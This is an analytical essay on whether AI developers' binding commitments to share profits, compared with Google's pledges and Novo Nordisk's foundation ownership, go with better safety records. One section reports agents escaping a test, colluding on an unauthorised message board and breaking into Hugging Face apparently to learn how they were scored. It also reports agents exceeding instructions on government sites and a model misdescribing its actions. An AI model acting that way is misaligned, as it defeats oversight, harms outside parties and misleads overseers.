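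The last reply does not apply to members who have died, so their record is better evidence, though 22 people are a small sample and gifts through donor-advised funds are easy to miss. If about a third of members keep a promise that nobody can enforce, such promises are worth something but much less than their face value. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Andrew Carnegie, who wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", did better. He gave away most of his fortune and moved the rest into a trust.

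In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute raises a broader objection, which would apply even if every donor paid in full. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she said of AI companies. She wants the public to decide what counts as altruism. A contract would not meet this objection if the donor still chose the cause. Musk's plan partly meets it, since the children will eventually spend the money as they like.

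### Signing for part of a sale

Founders Pledge, a charity based in London, asks entrepreneurs for less than the Giving Pledge does, but its members sign a legally binding commitment to donate a percentage of what they personally receive when they sell their companies. A founder who has signed for 5% and receives $100 million from a sale owes $5 million. The contract specifies a counterparty, a trigger and a formula, and founders sign it before they have the money, when promising it is easiest. O'Keefe and colleagues drew on personal philanthropy when they designed the Windfall Clause.

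For AI founders, the pledge's weak point is that a sale triggers payment. Someone who never sells may never owe anything, and very rich shareholders can avoid selling by living on loans secured against their stock. A contract for an AI founder would work better if it fell due on a fixed date and was payable in shares. Founders Pledge also depends on entrepreneurs' goodwill to recruit new members, so it may hesitate to sue a member who doesn't pay.

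A binding promise of 5% is not obviously better for charity than a revocable promise of 80%. Even if the founder is certain to pay the 5%, the 80% promise is worth more on average if it has more than about a 6% chance of being kept. A founder who has pledged 80% could also sign a contract now for the first 5%.

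## Older companies: Google's 2004 promises and foundation-owned firms

AI developers and their founders made most of their pledges too recently for anyone to know whether they will keep them. Google made two promises when it listed on the stock market in 2004, and there are now two decades of evidence about both. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, has a longer history. A foundation controls the company and receives part of its profits as an owner, so the foundation doesn't rely on a promise from the company.

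### A motto and a percentage

Larry Page and Sergey Brin made two promises in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the company's prospectus. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that Google would do better in the long run by doing good for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. They also intended to give employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a new Google Foundation.

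The motto had no legal force, as Boston 25 News notes, and the 1% promise was a statement of intent. But outsiders could at least compare the promised 1% with what Google later gave.

Google gradually gave less prominence to its motto, "Don't be evil". In 2015 it reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, whose code of conduct left out the phrase and told employees to "do the right thing" instead (Roberts, 2015). Google kept its own code, but after a revision in 2018 the motto appeared only once, near the end.

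Three former employees tried to enforce Google's "Don't Be Evil" motto in 2021, suing on the grounds that the company had broken its own code of conduct by firing them. Their lawyer argued that because Google could dismiss staff for violating the motto, the words had to mean something, according to WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*. The argument is reasonable, but Google settled the case in 2022, according to O’Brien's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*. Even a victory would have helped only people with an employment contract.

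### What became of the 1%

Google changed the plan within a year. In the *2004 Founders' Letter*, Brin explained that a traditional foundation was too narrow, because Google also wanted to invest in companies and influence public policy. The founders renamed the project Google.org.

*About Google.org* (Sandberg, 2005) made the terms much clearer in October 2005. It committed 3 million shares, 1% of those outstanding after the listing, which Google would donate or invest over a period of up to 20 years. Google would also donate or invest 1% of each year's profits. *Google Sets Aside $1 Billion for Causes* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) put the value of the shares at the time at $918 million, and 1% of the past year's profits at $9.7 million.

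Most of this wealth stayed inside the company. Google gave about $90 million in cash to the Google Foundation, a separate charity, and Sandberg expected no further donations to it for the foreseeable future. According to techpartner.news, Google counted this gift as about 300,000 of the 3 million pledged shares, so only about a tenth of the pledge had gone to a charity. The rest was for Google.org, a unit of Google. Jacquelline Fuller of Google.org told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that executives preferred to hold most of the resources outside a foundation.

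Suzie Boss describes the consequences in Stanford Social Innovation Review. As part of the company, Google.org could back for-profit businesses and lobby, but it had to go through the same budget process as any other department and didn't have to publish its spending. In January 2008 it announced five programmes that would guide its giving for five to ten years. After a review that autumn, it dropped the programme supporting entrepreneurs in developing countries, except for grants it had already promised.

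In February 2009 Google.org's head, Larry Brilliant, stepped aside, and the unit turned from grants towards engineering projects such as Flu Trends, which used web searches to detect outbreaks. Google (2009) restated the 1% commitment in the same announcement, but the Google Foundation awarded just $1.3 million that year. Charities that had expected support had no say in the move towards engineering, though it may have been sensible, since Google had thousands of engineers and its grant-makers had been slow to approve anything.

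Google said its $170 million of giving in 2009 met its 1% goals. One percent of its profits was $65 million, and a twentieth of the pledged shares, at roughly $500 each, was worth another $75 million, so $170 million would cover both. But the total included free advertising, which costs Google less than its list price if the space would otherwise go unsold. Google told Boss it had no tally for earlier years.

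Google.org's *Impact Report* (2025) makes a longer comparison possible. The first three rows of the table are rough estimates based on Google's published profits and share prices. Share splits had turned the original 3 million shares into 120 million by 2022.

| Measure | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| 1% of each year's net profit, 2004 to 2024 | $5.4 billion |
| 3 million shares, given away in equal parts over 20 years | $6 billion |
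| 3 million shares, transferred in 2005 and still held at the end of 2024 | $23 billion |
| Funding that Google.org and employees report since 2004 | Nearly $6 billion |
| Products that Google.org reports donating | Over $18 billion |

The reported $6 billion in funding is about enough to cover the profit pledge or the slow version of the equity pledge, but not both, and employees donated some of it. If free products count, Google has given more than it promised, and the original phrase "in some form" allows that reading. Its investments in companies might also count, and the $6 billion may not include them. Although the percentage made the promise measurable, Google still decided which contributions counted toward it.

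In 2017 Google.org made a simpler promise, committing $1 billion to organisations around the world. Five years later Google reported a total of more than $2 billion, again including employees' contributions. A target in dollars is easier to check, but it doesn't grow with the company. If Google had given all 3 million shares to an independent charity in 2005, their value would have risen about 25-fold by the end of 2024, though a cautious trustee might have sold them early.

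Outside investors did not force any of these changes. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, held 37.6% of the votes after the listing, and managers and directors together held 61.4%. The founders had argued that this control would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. It kept shareholders from overriding management's plans, but it did not give the intended recipients any way to stop management from changing them.

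### How a foundation owns Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that controls Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis. The two insulin companies that merged to form Novo Nordisk came under foundation ownership separately, one in the 1920s and the other in 1951, according to a 2026 presentation by the Foundation's chair (Sørensen, *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital*).

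At the end of 2024, Novo Holdings had 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's capital but 77.1% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*. Of every 100 shares, about 24 are A shares with ten votes each, and Novo Holdings owns all of them. The other 76 are B shares with one vote each, and Novo Holdings owns about four of these. That gives it about 244 of 316 votes.

The Foundation's income starts with ordinary dividends. When Novo Nordisk pays dividends, Novo Holdings receives its share, so managers can't pay other investors without also paying the charity's holding company. In 2025 Novo Holdings received DKK 15.4 billion in dividends from the two companies, or about $2.4 billion at 6.5 kroner to the dollar. It passed DKK 6 billion to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to the Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*.

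The Foundation awarded DKK 43 billion ($6.6 billion) through more than 6,000 grants between 2021 and 2025. Its annual payments rose from DKK 4.8 billion to DKK 7.7 billion ($1.2 billion) over the same period. New awards in 2025 were higher than payments, at DKK 10.9 billion, because many grants take years to pay out. Universities, hospitals and other research institutions in Denmark and its Nordic neighbours received most of the 2025 awards.

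The Foundation has a strong record of delivery, but it pays out slowly. Its payments in 2025 were about 1.1% of the DKK 694 billion in assets it holds through Novo Holdings, well below the roughly 5% required of American private foundations.

Relying on one company is also risky. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025 as Novo Nordisk's share price dropped, BioSpace reported. The Foundation still paid out more than in the previous year, helped by decades of diversification. Over the past ten years, about half of Novo Holdings' results have come from investments outside the two main companies.

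### Who can change the arrangement

Novo Nordisk tells its investors that the Foundation's statutes forbid the Foundation and Novo Holdings to sell the A shares. The Foundation may give up control only in limited circumstances, such as a merger or an issue of new shares, and only if its board considers this necessary to keep the business competitive. The board must then follow the procedure for amending the statutes and get the consent of the Danish foundation authority. Novo Nordisk's managers and other shareholders can't end the Foundation's control themselves, whereas Google's managers needed no outsider's permission to reorganise Google.org.

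Other protections are only policy. The Foundation says it wants each company to have an independent chair and a majority of independent directors. In 2025 it became worried about Novo Nordisk's performance and disagreed with several directors about the future board. Seven directors left at a meeting in November, and shareholders elected the Foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair Novo Nordisk's board as well. The Foundation acknowledges that holding both roles breaks the group's governance principles and says the arrangement will last no more than two to three years.

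The episode shows that the Foundation controls the company. Unlike Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, Novo Nordisk's departing directors could not reverse the outcome. But the Foundation used its control to improve the company's growth, not to make it more generous. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Foundation Governance*, the Foundation's legal purposes include providing a stable basis for the companies' business as well as its charitable aims. A foundation with both purposes can't always be relied on to put charity first.

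### When all the profits go to charity

Newman's Own, the American food company that the actor Paul Newman started in 1982, gives away all its profits and has given more than $600 million so far. The Newman's Own Foundation owns the whole company.

American law normally makes a private foundation reduce its stake in a business to about 20%. In 2018 Congress created an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting stock, if the company gives all its profits to charity apart from a reasonable reserve. No shareholder can object that too much money goes to charity, but the company also can't raise money by selling voting shares, so the arrangement suits a business with modest capital needs, such as a maker of salad dressing, better than one that needs to build data centres.

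### Research on foundation-owned firms

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to compare them with others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that the foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

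Thomsen and Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did no worse than other companies listed there in profitability, share returns or market value. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to be inefficient, because no owner gets rich by demanding better results.

Keeping a foundation's board separate from its company's board seems to help the company. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They scored each foundation's distance from its company, using measures such as how many directors sat on both boards. Companies with more distant foundations tended to perform better. This is a reason to worry about Sørensen's double role and OpenAI's overlapping boards, although well-run groups may simply be more likely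 to separate their boards.

Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so these comparisons don't prove that foundation ownership makes a company last. Suppose half of all new firms fail within ten years, and 80% of the rest survive another thirty. If founders donate a random selection of the ten-year-old survivors to foundations, 80% of the donated firms will reach the age of 40, compared with 40% of all new firms, even if foundation ownership has no effect.

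Comparing firms of the same age removes that error, but other differences are harder to measure. A founder who gives a company away may have been unusually patient and built a business that earns steady profits and rarely needs new investors. A foundation that is barred from selling its controlling shares also protects the company from takeovers, so the company survives as a separate firm whether or not it is better run. None of the three studies compares how much the companies gave to charity.

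### Why AI developers are a harder test

The records of Google and Novo Nordisk both support transferring shares early to a separate owner. But comparing two companies in different countries and industries can't show how much each feature contributed, and Novo Nordisk is famous partly because it succeeded. Neither company needed as much outside capital as AI developers do.

If Novo Nordisk sold $122 billion of new stock, the size of OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, Novo Holdings would have to buy about $34 billion of it to keep its 28.1% stake. That is five times what the Foundation awarded in grants from 2021 to 2025, and nearly a third of its assets.

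Special voting shares protect a foundation's control of a company but not its share of the profits. For every 100 existing shares, Novo Nordisk could issue about 170 new B shares before Novo Holdings lost its majority of the votes, but by then Novo Holdings' portion of the dividends would have fallen from 28% to about 10%. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's policy is therefore to hold at least 25.5% of the capital, which is practical for a profitable drug company that seldom needs new investors. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same risk of dilution.

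Anthropic's fund is also much larger. Google.org and Google's employees gave nearly $6 billion over two decades, less than a tenth of what the fund was worth when Anthropic listed. Google could easily afford its pledge, so its record is weak evidence of how a company behaves when keeping its word would cost it $70 billion.

Growth also makes grantmaking harder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had generations to learn how to choose grants, and it took four years to raise its annual payments by 59%. To pay out 5% of its assets a year, the much younger OpenAI Foundation would have to spend about seven times as much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025.

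## Do developers that bind themselves behave better?

The two AI developers with the strongest legal commitments to the public also get the best grades for safety. This fits the race model, in which firms that must share the prize have less reason to cut corners on safety. But the pattern depends on only two companies and on how one classifies Anthropic, and both companies have mixed records for 2026.

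### Five kinds of evidence

Outsiders can't see directly how careful a company is, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, starting with how it tests its models. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that started the Windfall Trust. Its reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time.

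Transparency is easier to check. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a description of how it wants its models to behave. But publishing these doesn't show that a company behaves well, because it can be open about a reckless plan.

Incidents are harder to compare because companies with more users tend to have more of them, and companies that look less carefully find fewer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI expected its review of past tests might uncover further incidents.

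Delaying a release costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise is. But a delay can also mean that the company built an unsafe model, and outsiders never learn about the models a company should have delayed but didn't.

The remaining evidence is about whether companies keep their promises, which Wang and colleagues examined for the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead measures how much companies have promised, by assessing twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The amount promised matters because a company can easily keep its word if it promises very little.

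### The grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

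The table gives the results for the main developers. "Governance" is the grade for one of the six domains.

| Developer | Commitment to share benefits | Score | Overall grade | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, with revocable pledges by its founders. It announced its fund after the grading | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Shares that a foundation already owns, plus the foundation's control of the board | 2.28 | C | C |
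| Google DeepMind | Statement of intent | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | No binding commitment publicly known | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | None in force. It gave up benefit corporation status in 2024 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No binding commitment publicly known | 0.47 | F | F |
| Microsoft | No binding commitment publicly known | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score fits a C because it is below 2.3, where a C+ starts. Two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek, and each got a D-.

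If Anthropic and OpenAI both count as bound, they average 2.47, compared with 1.11 for the other four graded companies in the table. That is a large gap, but chance could produce the same ranking. If six companies were ranked at random, any particular two would have a 1 in 15 chance of taking the top two places.

### Does the index already count commitments?

The comparison is partly circular because companies get credit in the index for binding commitments. One of the four governance indicators covers a company's legal structure, including public benefit status, limits on investors' returns and lasting commitments to share benefits. The other three concern whistleblowing.

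Double counting explains only a small part of the pattern, since the companies in the table stay in the same order when the governance domain is removed. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to 15.96 (6 × 2.66). Its B for governance means a score between 3.0 and 3.3, so its other five domains average between 2.53 and 2.59. The same calculation gives OpenAI 2.28 to 2.34 and Google DeepMind 2.01 to 2.07. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to between 0.19 and 0.31.

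Other biases are harder to remove. The reviewers could read about each company's legal structure, and those who approved of it may have judged the company's other practices more kindly.

Openness also raises a company's score on the index. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Companies earned credit just for answering, and they could describe good practices they hadn't published. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

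### Moving one company

When the institute graded Anthropic, the company was bound in some ways, but hardly at all in how it shared its gains. It had not yet announced its fund, and its founders could revoke their pledges. An observer who counts only binding commitments to share money or equity would therefore group Anthropic with the unbound companies.

This raises the average for the unbound companies from 1.11 to 1.42 and puts the company with the best score among them. OpenAI, which ranks second with 2.28, is the only bound company left. A company picked at random from the six would rank first or second a third of the time.

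Scores also differ widely among unbound companies. Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points more than Meta, although neither has a binding commitment, while OpenAI scored only 0.27 more than Google DeepMind. The institute also marked the quality of whistleblowing policies out of 10, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4.

Changes in grades over time don't clearly favour binding commitments either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, although it had recently given its foundation a large block of shares. Meta rose from D to D+ without any such commitment. Both changes are small, and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions.

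### OpenAI's break-in and its delays

The index's evidence ends before the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test calculated their scores.

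The break-in came nine months after the recapitalisation, which confirmed that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation could halt the release of a model. A veto over releases does not prevent accidents during testing, and the Foundation's shares, which gave it a financial interest in OpenAI's success, did not make the test environment more secure.

OpenAI then slowed down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, it cited the break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety framework. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold.

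In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without authorisation. A week later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported, and did not always describe its own actions accurately.

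Shelving a flagship model the day before a developer conference was embarrassing and probably expensive, so it is evidence that OpenAI was being cautious. It is weaker evidence that the Foundation's control led to the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the Foundation's safety committee may oversee such decisions, but Jain attributed this one to the company's own standards. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the break-in, which would have given any company a reason to be careful. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

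OpenAI had earlier loosened its written rules. It had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it might release one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model, Fortune (2025) reported. After the break-in it promised stricter rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Its managers could make both changes because the rules are company policy.

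### Anthropic's retreat and its delay

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but now it would only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

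On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

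Less than two weeks later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, whereas OpenAI slowed down after a break-in. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

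Anthropic's military work also gives evidence on both sides. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and this cost it a contract. But the institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

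### The promise that four companies weakened

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies had backed away from promising to release new systems only with adequate safety measures.

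Only two of these four companies had strong legal commitments to the public, yet all four weakened their promises to pause. Those promises were just company policies, and putting shares in a foundation does not make a policy harder to change. The obvious remedy is to make the safety promise itself binding, for example by requiring an independent body's consent before the company weakens it.

Competition also seems to have outweighed any effect of sharing pledges on companies' willingness to slow down. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they could support a slowdown, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, joined in. If the pledges to share had made coming second much less harmful, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have set weaker conditions than Google DeepMind. They did not, but their rivals had made no matching pledges,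 and the race model predicts a much smaller effect in that case.

### Do responsible firms pay less?

Responsible firms might find it easier to recruit, which would reward them for good conduct. Nyborg and Zhang (2011), in *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?*, tested this with official records on about 109,000 full-time employees in Norway. They measured each firm's reputation using surveys in which students and young professionals named up to five ideal employers and said what they associated with each. A firm's score was the share of people naming it who associated it with social responsibility.

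Nyborg and Zhang's headline estimate is that a firm with a score of 1 would pay wages 38% lower than a firm with a score of 0. They treat a difference in the logarithm of wages as a percentage, which is approximately correct only for small differences, so the 38% should be 32%. No firm scored above 0.88. The table converts their estimates to exact percentages and adds the wage gap between firms whose scores differ by 0.18, about one standard deviation.

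| What the comparison takes into account | Estimate | Pay gap between scores of 0 and 1 | Pay gap for a typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' backgrounds and region | -0.38 | 32% | 7% |
| Also industry (men) | -0.24 | 21% | 4% |
| Also the firm's other qualities, such as innovation (men) | -0.18 | 17% | 3% |
| The same (women) | -0.06 | 6% | 1% |

Much of the original gap therefore exists because some industries both pay less and have better reputations. The smaller effect for women is hard to explain. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* suggests that women may more often have jobs that are themselves socially responsible, which the study's broad job categories would miss.

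The sample also leaves out firms that few or no people chose as an ideal employer. The records gave annual pay without hours, so shorter hours could explain part of the gap. Nyborg and Zhang found no clear relationship in a smaller sample of about 3,000 people a year who reported their own hourly wages. A firm's reputation among students can also differ from its conduct.

Vanessa Burbano's research, as described by Columbia Business School, is consistent with the main result. She found that workers asked for less pay from companies that prominently advertised their social responsibility, and that the best performers gave up the most pay. But a company can advertise its responsibility without binding itself to anything. If workers can't tell a binding commitment from a statement of intent, the company can save on wages with either one. Lower wages also don't make a company test its models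 more thoroughly.

### Do benefit corporations act differently?

Research on public benefit corporations has covered their legal form more than their conduct. *The Future or Fancy?*, by Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, studied whether and how companies were adopting the form. Supporters hoped it would reform capitalism, while critics expected companies to use it as a disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. Adoption figures can't settle that argument. That would require comparing wages, pollution, safety or donations at similar companies with and without the legal status.

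In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), the law professor Jens Dammann gives a reason to expect public benefit status to make little difference at listed companies. Delaware lets them drop the status by amending their charters, and even those that keep it may abandon their social goals under pressure from investors.

xAI went through the whole cycle in about a year. It became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023, promising a positive impact on society and the environment, and gave up the status in May 2024. It nevertheless went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers later found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Its low grade fits the idea that unbound companies behave worse, but the legal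 status was so easy to drop that it may never have influenced the company's conduct.

### Four explanations

If the pattern in the grades is real, binding commitments might cause better conduct, or careful founders might choose both. Companies might also adopt binding terms to improve their reputation. If the pattern is a coincidence, binding commitments and conduct are unrelated.

Developers that bind themselves could behave better even if binding has no effect, because careful founders may be more likely to bind their companies. Suppose 40 of 100 developers have careful founders, and 30 of those 40 bind themselves, compared with 10 of the other 60. Suppose also that 80% of the developers with careful founders are safe and 20% of the others are, whether or not they have bound themselves. Then 26 of the 40 bound developers are safe (24 with careful founders and 2 others), or 65%, compared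 with 18 of the 60 unbound developers, or 30%. In this example, a law that forced every developer to bind itself would not make any of them safer.

Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What an observer should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| The commitment causes better conduct | Conduct improves after a commitment takes effect, even at a company that accepted it reluctantly, and gets worse if the commitment lapses |
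| Careful founders choose both | Conduct was already good before the commitment, and it changes when the founders leave |
| Companies bind themselves for reputation | Commitments appear just before listings, lawsuits or new laws, and conduct improves mainly where outsiders can see it |
| There is no relation | The gap disappears as more companies and years are added |

Anthropic's high grade came before its fund, which favours the founders' explanation over the idea that the fund made the company careful. The fund came a month before the stock market listing, so its timing also fits the reputation explanation. Both explanations can be partly true, since sincere founders also care what investors and regulators think of them.

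OpenAI offers a better test of whether binding commitments cause better conduct, because it kept its nonprofit in control only after the attorneys general stepped in. If the structure works, OpenAI's conduct should improve relative to that of Google DeepMind, which has similar technology and competition but no such foundation. A few more editions of the index could show this, although it will be hard to separate the Foundation's effect from that of the scare caused by the break-in.

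If the Foundation's safety committee stopped a profitable release that OpenAI's managers wanted, and the managers obeyed, that one decision could be more informative than several years of grades. Neither the managers' own caution nor their wish for a good reputation would easily explain it. The equivalent test at Anthropic will come when most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. If the company stays careful under managers who did not choose its structure, more of that care can be attributed to the structure.
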